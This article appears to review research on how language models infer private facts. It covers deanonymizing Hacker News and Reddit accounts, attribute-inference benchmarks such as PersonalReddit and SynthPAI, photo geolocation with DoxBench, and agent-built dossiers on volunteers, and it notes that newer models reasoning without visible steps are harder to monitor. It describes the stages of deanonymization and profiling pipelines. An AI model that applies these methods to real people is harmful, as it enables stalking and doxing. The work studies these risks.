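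Real facts make such scores harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together so often that it answers correctly without using the year or the Games. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Only inference shows that a model can discover something new, though a shortcut can harm privacy just as much.

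In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend and an enemy, so the researchers could ask two-hop questions, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The models recalled up to 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of these questions.

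The researchers then added statements that combined facts about some of the people, such as when a person's friend was born. The best of the nine methods they tried raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for those people, including ones the models had never been given two-hop questions about. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2%. The models had apparently learned connections between particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

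If the same holds for large models, latent reasoning puts celebrities at greater risk than private individuals. Many texts on the internet combine facts about Tesla, whereas a private person may appear in two documents that nobody has connected. But the largest model in this study had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. Karmim and colleagues argue that greater size would not help, because their models lacked the right examples, not capacity. They leave open whether ordinary text, in which related facts often occur together, could supply those examples. The finding also gives a private person no protection if both documents are in the same prompt.

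### Facts scattered through the training data

The experiment in *Connecting the Dots* seems to contradict all this. A model identified an unnamed city as Paris by combining distances that appeared in separate documents, without writing any steps.

The set-up explains much of the difference. The researchers gave code names to five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of each one's distance from known cities, with small errors added. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so any single statement revealed little. A model that treats "City 50337" as another name for Paris will predict all 5,000 distances better, so training pushes the model towards that conclusion thousands of times. The training on Russ and Hay did not reward connecting the marriage and the birthplace of the couples in the test.

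On this reading, the model infers the city during training, not when someone asks about it. When someone asks what people eat in City 50337, the model only has to combine one newly learned fact, that City 50337 is Paris, with what it already knows about Paris. Balesni and colleagues found that models can sometimes combine a new fact with existing knowledge in this way without written steps.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training statements in a prompt and asked the original model the same questions, again without a chain of thought. It did worse than the fine-tuned model and essentially failed the city task. So putting the facts in a prompt doesn't always make an inference easier. Linking two facts is a short step, but locating a city from 200 imprecise distances takes a calculation that the model failed to do without written steps. The researchers did not test whether a chain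 of thought would have helped, so the experiment only shows what a model can infer without one.

The other tasks included estimating the bias of a coin from individual tosses and working out a mathematical function from pairs of numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. Performance was uneven, however, and the models failed completely on some functions.

Researchers have since found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models could describe behaviour they had learned in fine-tuning. It also mentions experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that their training data supported than from sources it contradicted, as if they had inferred which were reliable. If a developer wants to keep a secret out of a model that answers immediately, two stray clues in the training data may be harmless, but 5,000 consistent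 ones may not be.

### Finding the person behind an account

Real investigations involve many vague clues rather than two clear facts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) studies deanonymization, the linking of a pseudonymous account to a named person or to another account.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on what remained. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and wrongly named 25, a precision of 90%. It gave no name for almost all the others. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, it correctly identified between 25% and 52% of people, with a precision of 72–90%.

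All of these people had revealed who they were, so the researchers could check the answers. They were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them with certainty.

The agent had its training, a search engine and its reasoning all at once, so these figures can't show how much the reasoning contributed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the work of the model from that of the search engine. They therefore built a second system without web access and divided its work into four stages:

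1. **Extract.** A model condenses each person's posts into a short profile, with details such as jobs and interests.
2. **Search.** Software represents the meaning of each profile as a list of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the best candidates and chooses one or none. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system ranks its matches by confidence and discards those below a chosen threshold.

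In the main test, the system had to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For comparison, the researchers adapted a classical method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The adapted version compared people on a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The table shows each method's recall at three levels of precision.

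| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The whole rise from 0.1% to 45.1% can't be credited to reasoning, partly because the classical method used only the fixed attributes, while the search stage could use anything in a person's profile. The reasoning stage also adds two more language models, which bring information about companies, cities and careers from their training, and it changes how the system scores its confidence. Some of the jump from 4.4% to 36.0% may therefore come from that added information or from better scoring.

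Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the amount of reasoning. The researchers kept the profiles, candidates and models the same and changed only how much effort the checking model spent on each match. At 99% precision, the models found 45.1% of the people at high effort and 36.0% at low effort. The difference is about 90 people, with about four or five wrong matches in either case. The 95% confidence intervals, 42–48% and 33–39%, don't overlap.

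At 90% precision, the extra effort made no measurable difference. This may be because the checking model received only the one candidate that an earlier model had chosen, so more reasoning could help it tell good matches from bad ones but could not help it find anyone the earlier model had missed. Better checking matters most when the system must make very few mistakes, as it would for a stalker who needs one correct name or a government that wants to arrest people on the strength of a match.

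The comparison is between more reasoning and less, and it includes no test of the same models without reasoning, so it can't show how much the first few steps contributed.

### Matching people by the films they discuss

Extra effort helped more when the clues were weaker. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in a large general forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the general forum and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts, then asked the system to match the accounts using only what the posts revealed about films. On average, each person's two accounts shared 2.5 films.

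At 90% precision, high effort matched 8.5% of the users and low effort 5.2%. At 99% precision, the figures were 2.8% and 1.4%. These are large relative gains, but high effort still left more than nine in ten users unmatched. The amount users had revealed made a much bigger difference, and more reasoning could not make up for missing clues. At 90% precision, high effort matched 3.1% of users whose accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

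The models may have read some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts during training. The researchers argue that memory alone can't explain their results, because more reasoning improved them. But the experiments with Russ and Hay show that written steps can help a model use facts it has memorised, so more reasoning might have helped the models remember an account as well as analyse it. The comparison between high and low reasoning effort still measures the effect of reasoning, but some of that effect could depend on knowledge that a model with different training would lack.

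### When most accounts have no match

In the LinkedIn and film tests, everyone the system looked for was somewhere among the candidates. A real searcher often looks for people who aren't there, and each of them is an opportunity for a false match. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect. Let π be the share of people who have a match among the candidates. Of those people, the system matches a share *t* correctly and a share *m* to the wrong account. Of the people without a match, it wrongly matches a share *f*. Then:

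precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*)

They applied the formula to another set of Reddit users, whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later account, a year apart. When every account had a match, their strongest system found about a third of the users at 99% precision. They calculated that a simpler version would still find at least 9% at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

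That last claim needs more evidence. For precision to reach 90% under those conditions, *f* can be at most about one in a million. The researchers tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a small rate. Even if the system had made no false matches among the 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, and precision would then be about 1.5%. The system may work well for a searcher who has good reason to think the person is among the candidates, but nobody has shown that it could safely search for everyone.

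### Switching reasoning on and off

*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly by turning it off in Qwen-3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without a chain of thought. The model answered questions designed to elicit sensitive content, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Without any defence, 74% of the answers leaked something sensitive with reasoning off and 84% with reasoning on.

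They repeated the test with a defence called SemSIEdit, which starts with an instruction to avoid sensitive or unverified claims. One AI agent then looks for sensitive content in the draft answer and another rewrites the flagged passages, for up to three rounds. With this defence, switching reasoning on lowered leakage from 47% to 42% and raised the answers' usefulness score from 4.03 to 4.61 out of 10.

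The researchers suggest that reasoning allows an undefended model to "connect the dots" between harmless facts, and they cite Pozen's work on the mosaic theory. Their measure can't confirm this because it counts reputational damage and dangerous misinformation as leakage, along with private traits. Many of the questions came from fact-checking sites and contained false claims. A model that reasons might instead write a more detailed defence of a false rumour, which would count as leakage even though the model had inferred nothing true about anyone.

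The differences are also fairly small. People rechecked roughly 200 answers for GPT-5. If each condition had about that many, the rise from 74% to 84% would probably be real, but the fall from 47% to 42% could easily be due to chance.

The test of the defence covered 13 models. On average, leakage fell from 78% to 55% with the cautionary instruction alone and to 51% with the full process, so most of the improvement came from the instruction. The average usefulness score fell from 6.04 to 5.45. Several models became safer mainly by deleting text. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cut its answers from about 1,480 characters to 394. But GPT-5 wrote longer answers that explained what was uncertain.

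### Private data in the written reasoning

Reasoning in steps also creates new text in which private facts can appear. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues gave models profiles of invented users, with 26 details such as age and health conditions, and asked them whether to share a particular detail in a situation such as booking a restaurant. The researchers told the models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning. Of the eight reasoning models, the one that followed this instruction most often used a placeholder about 5% of the time. Between 19% and 78% of the written reasoning contained private data, depending on the model.

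The researchers then forced three of the models to lengthen their reasoning from 175 tokens (short pieces of text) to 1,050. The share of final answers that kept private data private rose by about 10 percentage points, but private data also appeared more often in the reasoning, by about 12 points. Two of the models also became less useful because they more often withheld details that they should have shared.

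In both this experiment and the defended test of Qwen-3-8B, the model had instructions to protect privacy, and its answers were safer when it reasoned more. Reasoning may help a model pursue whatever aim it has, in which case its effect on privacy would depend partly on the instructions. But when Green and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models built from them, some of the reasoning models leaked more in their answers, in one case by 27 points. The reasoning models had further training, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

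Most of these leaks involved no inference. The researchers examined 100 cases of private data in the reasoning and classified about three quarters of the leaks as simple repetition of a single detail, such as the user's age. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps models discover secrets. It does provide good evidence that a model's written reasoning needs as much protection as its answers, because some models accidentally continued their reasoning in the answer. In about 25% of cases on average, a simple attack also extracted private data from the reasoning that a similar attack on the prompt had missed.

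An obvious remedy is to filter the reasoning before the model uses it. Green and colleagues tried this by replacing every private detail in the reasoning with a placeholder. On average, privacy in the answers improved by about 3 percentage points and usefulness fell by about 8. A filter might also catch an inference as the model writes it, such as the expense assistant's conclusion that its user is looking for another job.

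But 2026 models do more without visible steps, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). A filter on written reasoning will therefore miss more of what they infer. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The previous best was about six minutes. A maths problem usually includes all the facts needed to solve it, much like a prompt that contains all four Fort Alder documents. To find out whether a model has connected those documents, a developer would have to examine its answer as well as its reasoning.

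## What attribute-inference benchmarks measure and what they have found

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify who had written a set of posts. Other researchers have a more modest goal, called attribute inference, which is to guess a person's traits, such as age, home or income, from text or images that don't state them. A correct guess can do harm even if it doesn't reveal a name, for instance if an employer works out that a job applicant is ill.

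Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. A model's score is usually the share of its guesses that match those answers. The score is reliable only if the recorded answers are correct, and researchers can't check some of them, such as the income of an anonymous Reddit user.

### Labelling 520 Reddit users

Researchers had used computers to guess writers' sex and age from text for years, but most of the programs were trained for only one or two traits. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general-purpose language models could guess eight traits without special training. Its dataset, PersonalReddit, has 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded whatever they could infer about each writer's age, sex, education,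 occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how certain they were of each answer and how hard it had been to reach.

The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest inferences. The models got only the comments, their dates, and a list of options for traits such as income. Each model had to reason step by step and then give three guesses in order of likelihood.

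The main test used the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5% of them with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its three guesses. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, matched 51% with its first guess.

In one published example, a writer complains about always getting stuck at a junction on their commute, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common. Staab and colleagues invented the comment to protect real users, but modelled it closely on their data.

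The human labelling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times as fast at about a hundredth of the cost. Part of the difference in speed came from sending eight requests at a time. Sending them one at a time might have taken up to 3.7 hours, which is still about 30 times as fast as a person.

### What counts as a correct guess

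An age guess counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. If the label was Cleveland and the model answered Ohio, the researchers recorded the guess as "less precise" rather than correct. But they accepted "London" when the label was only "United Kingdom", although nobody had established that the writer lived there. Software compared the simplest answers, GPT-4 judged less obvious matches, and a person decided the remaining cases.

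*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that traits with few possible values, such as sex, are easier to guess than cities or occupations. In PersonalReddit, sex has two options, relationship status four, income five and education six. With three different guesses, a random guesser would be right about relationship status 75% of the time and about sex every time, which makes the 95.2% figure less impressive. Sex also accounts for 279 of the 1,066 labels, which raises the overall score. If each of the eight traits counted equally, GPT-4's first-guess accuracy would be 81%.

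Always guessing the most common value can do better than guessing at random. If 80% of the labelled writers were men, a program that always answered "male" would score 80% without reading any text. In another test, Staab and colleagues used posts by 1,900 Twitter users from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, so always answering "male" would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 scored 90%, which is good evidence that it can infer sex from what people write.

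In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple programs to infer a person's sex, age group, country or personality type from a single Reddit comment, using comments by people who had stated the trait themselves. They scored the programs by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each group and then averages across groups. Sex was the easiest trait to infer, with an average score 0.25 higher than always guessing the most common group.

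That improvement is smaller than it looks. In a forum with equal numbers of men and women, always guessing one sex gives a macro F1 of 0.33 and tossing a coin gives 0.50, so an improvement of 0.25 from 0.33 brings the score to only about 0.58. Agarwalla and Sayer also selected the forums and traits that had looked most promising in earlier runs. Their programs were much weaker than GPT-4, but the result suggests that one ordinary comment usually reveals little about its author's sex. Reddit users may also describe themselves falsely, which limits how high a program can legitimately score.

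### Replacing real people with invented ones

Staab and colleagues kept PersonalReddit private to protect the people in it, so outsiders can't check its labels. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using invented people. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight traits and a writing style. AI agents then played these characters in 103 discussions, with instructions to hint at their profiles without stating them. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, has 7,823 comments and 1,110 answers about the characters.

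Individual synthetic comments are hard to tell apart from genuine Reddit comments. Forty people who tried were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They did not judge whole comment histories, which might be easier to recognise as artificial.

SynthPAI's main advantage is that the true answers are known. A human reader inferred traits from the comments, and these labels matched the profiles only 83% of the time. Nobody can make the same check on PersonalReddit. A second labeller agreed with the first on 222 of 246 PersonalReddit answers, but two people can draw the same wrong conclusion from a misleading comment. If the PersonalReddit labels were also right 83% of the time, GPT-4's true accuracy could be from about 68% to 98%. The real range is probably narrower, because the main test left out the least certain labels.

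Yukhymenko and colleagues then removed the answers on which the reader and the profile disagreed. If a 60-year-old character used slang that made readers think she was 25, her age would not be in the benchmark, although real people like her are the ones a model is likely to get wrong. This makes SynthPAI easier than real life. It is also harder in one respect, because real users sometimes state their age or city and the characters had to avoid doing so. GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, about 10 points below its score on real posts, and the researchers think the lack of such statements is a main reason.

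Synthetic text may also make the test circular. A model asked to write like a plumber from Glasgow may draw on the same stereotypes that another model later uses to guess the character's job and city. Real plumbers in Glasgow may leave fewer clues, or different ones.

Invented people at least avoid the problem that a model may have been trained on a real user's posts. Staab and colleagues had tested for this by asking models to continue 720 long comments from their beginnings. The models reproduced little beyond web addresses and well-known jokes. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but a model could have learned where a user lives without memorizing the sentence that revealed it. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its comments and answers too.

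### Newer scores on text

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues report the most detailed recent scores, including GPT-5 results added in a revision. They first gave GPT-5 all of a character's comments in a single prompt. They then used AutoProfiler, a system in which four AI agents read the comments in small batches and keep correcting a profile. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-4's earlier results for comparison.

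| Attribute | GPT-4, PersonalReddit (2023) | GPT-4, SynthPAI (2024) | GPT-5, SynthPAI, one prompt (revised 2026) | GPT-5, SynthPAI, agents (revised 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
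| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

With one prompt, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by less than 5 points on every trait. The agents improved GPT-5's score by up to 19 points, so how the system processed the comments mattered more than the choice between the two models. Models released since GPT-5 may well do better.

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to progress. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports SynthPAI scores of 70.6% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both below the 76% that GPT-4 scored in 2024. The newer models probably weren't worse at inferring attributes. Small differences in the instructions or in the rules for scoring near misses could explain the gap.

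Yan and colleagues also collected a new set of real Reddit posts, on which GPT-4o scored 78.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%. Every percentage they report for this set corresponds to a whole number out of 70, so the set probably has only 70 answers. The two models would then differ by four answers, which could easily be due to chance.

For some Twitter users, who were academic researchers and doctoral students, Du and colleagues checked AutoProfiler's conclusions against the users' professional web pages. They first masked names, places and numbers in the tweets. With GPT-5, about 90% of the conclusions were right. This is better evidence than agreement with a reader's guess, because the web pages are independent of the tweets. But academics with public home pages are not typical users, and Du and colleagues think that academics' formal, explicit style makes them easier to profile than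 celebrities.

AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample and accepted every attribute the system had rated as high-confidence. Their check shows that the system's interpretations of the posts were similar to a person's, but they had no independent record of the users' lives, so they and the system could both have been wrong about the same user.

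### Working out where a photograph was taken

Location benchmarks for photographs can have much better labels, because a phone can record its coordinates when it takes a picture. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, built DoxBench from 500 photos they took with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. They staged more than 100 scenes to resemble what people post online, including selfies near houses. A model sees a photo without its coordinates and proposes an address, and software measures the distance from that address to the recorded coordinates. Luo and colleagues call a guess precise if it is within 564 metres, a threshold taken from the definition of sensitive location data in California's privacy law.

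The researchers compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of locating photos but could search the web. The table shows some of the results from 2025. The percentages of precise guesses are out of all the photos, including those for which the model gave no usable address.

| Who guessed the location | Gave a usable address | Precise, one guess | Precise, three guesses | Median error, one guess |
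| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | – | 37.2 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 22.0% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 22.0% | 4.4 km |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 20.1% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 13.8% | 19.4% | 6.1 km |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 7.1% | 0.4 km |

GPT-4o has by far the smallest median error, but only because it answered so rarely. To combine accuracy with willingness to answer, Luo and colleagues propose a measure called GLARE:

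GLARE = 100 × [*H* + *r* log₂(*A* / π*d*₁*d*₂)]

*r* is the share of photos for which the model gives a usable address, *A* is the Earth's land area, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the median and mean errors. The logarithm measures, in bits, how much the guesses narrow the search area. GPT-5's score of 1,634 corresponds to 16.3 bits, compared with 13.1 for the non-experts. *H* measures how unpredictable it is whether the model will answer. It is largest when the model answers half the time, so a model can gain up to one bit just by answering unpredictably.

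The most private photos were the hardest to locate. Averaged over models, the share of precise guesses was 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes without people than for photos of people in public places, and almost 3 points lower still for photos of people at home. The share was about 3.5% when the only clues were in reflections, such as those in car bodies.

DoxBench covers one state, but its images are closer to private life than those in many other sets. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of those other sets, GeoComp, which comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players try to locate street scenes. Researchers still use DoxBench, for instance in *GeoCloak* (2026), which notes that deleting a photo's GPS data leaves all the visual clues in place. *GEO-Detective* (2025) lets a model use extra tools as well as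 reason in steps, so scores for such a system also depend on the tools.

### Photo answers with and without a chain of thought

In their text benchmarks, Staab, Yukhymenko and their colleagues use standard instructions that ask every model to reason step by step, so we can't tell from the scores what the steps contribute. Luo and colleagues compared results with and without step-by-step reasoning for photos, by asking four models that do not reason at length by default to examine the visual clues before giving an address.

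When the models used reasoning on photos for which they had already given an address without it, the share of precise guesses rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4, it rose from 24.5% to 30.9%, or about six more photos out of 94. But when Claude Opus 4 could make three guesses, its precision fell slightly with reasoning, and it gave a usable address less often.

Luo and colleagues report further gains on photos for which the models had originally given no usable address. The share of precise guesses on these photos rose from zero to between 3% and 12%, depending on the model. The starting figure had to be zero because the photos were chosen for lacking a usable address, so some of this gain may come from the models answering more often rather than from better inference.

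Turning on Claude Sonnet 4's built-in reasoning had the opposite effect. The model gave a usable address for 9% of the photos instead of 23%, and the share of all photos for which its guess was precise fell from 4.9% to 3.3%. A larger fraction of the addresses it gave were precise, but it may have answered only the easier photos. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, did nearly as well as o3, which does. These results are consistent with a modest benefit from reasoning on photos, but they don't isolate it.

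### One telling clue or several

The hook turn example needs only one clue and one piece of general knowledge. To test whether a model can combine facts, a benchmark would need a condition like the one Qiao and colleagues set for AI agents, that no single piece of information supports the conclusion.

SynthPAI does not meet this condition. It aims for traits that a reader could infer from individual comments, and it labels each comment separately. It has roughly four labelled comments for every answer about a character. Reading more comments can help a model confirm or correct a guess, but the model seldom has to combine clues that would be useless alone.

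PersonalReddit also consists mostly of easy cases. The labellers put about three quarters of the answers in the two lowest difficulty levels, which include cases where the person more or less states the answer. A published example from the third level comes closer to truly combining facts. A writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, so the writer was about six then and would be about 60 in 2023. But all the personal facts are in one comment, and the rest is common knowledge.

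A higher difficulty rating doesn't necessarily mean that the inference involves more facts. In an example from the hardest level, someone recalls an elaborate baptism and childhood outings to ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The answer is Athens, and although the baptism helps, a reader who recognises the ruins hardly needs it.

To test how many clues a model needs, Staab and colleagues used commercial software to mask places, names, dates and numbers in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, so many writers had revealed where they lived in more than one way, for example through local slang. Across the five traits in this test, accuracy fell by 41 points at the easiest level but only 8 at the hardest. The 8-point drop is weak evidence because it amounts to one of the 13 answers at that level.

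Du and colleagues added false clues to SynthPAI by replacing 10% of each character's comments with other characters' comments. AutoProfiler's accuracy fell only slightly. This also suggests that most answers had support from several comments, so losing or contradicting one had little effect.

With photos, Luo and colleagues split the task between two models in a system called GeoMiner. One lists the visible clues, and the other uses the list to choose an address. On photos that the models had originally answered, this raised the share of precise guesses by an average of 6.4 points over a chain of thought alone. The photos contained no new information, so a model evidently doesn't always make full use of the clues it is given.

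The clues that models mentioned most often included architecture, vegetation and lighting, which seldom identify a street by themselves. However, Luo and colleagues counted clues only in answers that had found the right metropolitan area, so it's impossible to tell which clues made a correct answer more likely. A model's written explanation may also leave out whatever determined its answer.

### From a score to an ordinary person's risk

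The people in PersonalReddit probably revealed more than most, because Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums that seemed likely to contain personal details, such as those for particular cities or for women's health. Even so, the labellers could confidently infer only about two of the eight traits per person. They had a usable location label for 232 of the 520 profiles, and GPT-4 matched about 200 of those labels. That gives it a score of 86% on location, but a confirmed location for only 38% of all users. It had a confirmed income for about 5% of users.

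The score does not cover guesses about people without a label. If someone asked GPT-4 for the location of all 520 users, and it was right for one in ten of the 288 without a label, it would be right for about 44% overall. Whoever used the guesses would not know which users had a label.

AutoProfiler rated its confidence at least 4 out of 5 for 98% of the attributes it inferred about Reddit users, so using those ratings to filter out doubtful guesses would remove very few.

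The amount people post also matters. PersonalReddit averages 11 comments per user, compared with 857 posts and comments per user in Du and colleagues' Reddit test. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less effective against people who post little, but argue that privacy is generally about the worst case, so an attack matters even if it works only on a small group.

The eight standard traits are also not the ones people most want to hide. None is a diagnosis, a religion or a sexual orientation, and many users would not mind a stranger guessing their sex, the trait models infer best. More than half of what AutoProfiler inferred about Reddit users was sensitive information such as health problems and family matters, but Du and colleagues had no true answers to check the inferences against.

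The photo scores could overstate the risk because Luo and colleagues deliberately included house numbers, licence plates and other identifying details that many ordinary photos lack. But the team also scored each photo separately, which could understate the risk to someone who posts fifty pictures from the same flat. A searcher would have fifty chances to locate it, and several guesses that pointed to the same street would stand out from the scattered errors.

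## Whether AI changes what can be found out or only what it costs

A determined stalker could compare fifty photographs of the same flat without AI. Anyone from Melbourne could recognise a hook turn, and a colleague could recognise the nurse. Some people conclude that language models expose nothing new, because they rely on clues that a skilled investigator would notice. Others reply that most people were safe only because nobody would pay an investigator to look into them. On that view, cheap inference removes that protection even if it finds nothing that an expensive investigation would have missed.

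Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used an AI agent to identify Hacker News users by name. In *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, Paleka told The Verge that everything the model found "in principle could be found by a human investigator". Lermen said that "the economics are totally different now", since the agent had cost only $1 to $4 per profile. Both statements can be true, and the dispute is over whether what matters for privacy is what can be found or what people can afford to find.

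Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, then measured the difference in cost. They argue that people have had privacy online because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". Courts sometimes protect this kind of obscurity. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to stop linking to a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt when people searched for his name, although the notice was lawfully public and stayed in the newspaper's archive.

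### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

The researchers built an agent that investigates a named person and writes a dossier. It starts with a name and enough detail to rule out other people who share it. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for a Russian security news site, writes that the agent can use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks, but not closed government or company systems. The researchers have not released the agent because it could be misused.

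After an ethics review, the researchers produced dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% came across at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprises was 11. According to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

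One dossier dated a volunteer's previous relationship to 2017–2019 and suggested that the current one might also go back to 2017. The volunteer confirmed that the overlap revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another dossier gave a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere on the internet. The agent had worked it out from the family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. A third dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. The agent inferred the first two findings but may simply have found this one in an old report.

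The volunteers knew their own lives, so they could judge the answers better than the people who labelled strangers' Reddit comments. But a score of 8.2 is an overall impression, and doesn't mean that 82% of the claims were right. About 50 volunteers also didn't finish the process, and their dossiers may have been duller or more upsetting than the rest.

People who volunteer for such a study also aren't necessarily typical. They may have less to hide than others, or more information about themselves online. The agent inferred some people's time zones from records of when they saved changes to code, and most people leave no such records.

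### Three investigators and 88 questions

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to compile a similar dossier. They had no particular expertise in this, so the researchers also hired three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

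The investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly in about four hours per person, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for about $16. When it could spend about $70 per person, it answered 78% correctly.

Seven people is a very small sample. Each accounts for about 13 questions, or 14% of the total, so one volunteer whose questions were unusually easy for the agent could have raised its score considerably. The difference in cost is more certain. Even if the agent had needed the full $70 to match the investigators, it would have cost only a quarter as much as they did.

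The investigators also could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, which was a serious handicap. A neighbour might have told them in five minutes who lived at an address. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could replace a private investigator. It is more relevant to someone who wants to investigate thousands of people from a desk and could not visit them all anyway.

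Other studies have found even larger savings, such as the roughly hundredfold cut in cost in Staab and colleagues' test on Reddit comments. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre on automated decision-making, used language models to infer personal traits from more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 people. The models cost less than 1/200 as much as human analysts and worked 50 times as fast. In both studies the researchers gave the model the evidence, whereas Paleka and colleagues' agent had to search for it, which probably explains much of the difference in savings.

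### The bill for 1,000 people

At these prices, investigating 1,000 people would cost the following amounts.

| Who investigates | Questions answered correctly | Cost per person | Cost for 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional investigators | 55% | $284 | $284,000 |
| Agent with a small budget | 55% | $16 | $16,000 |
| Agent with a larger budget | 78% | $70 | $70,000 |

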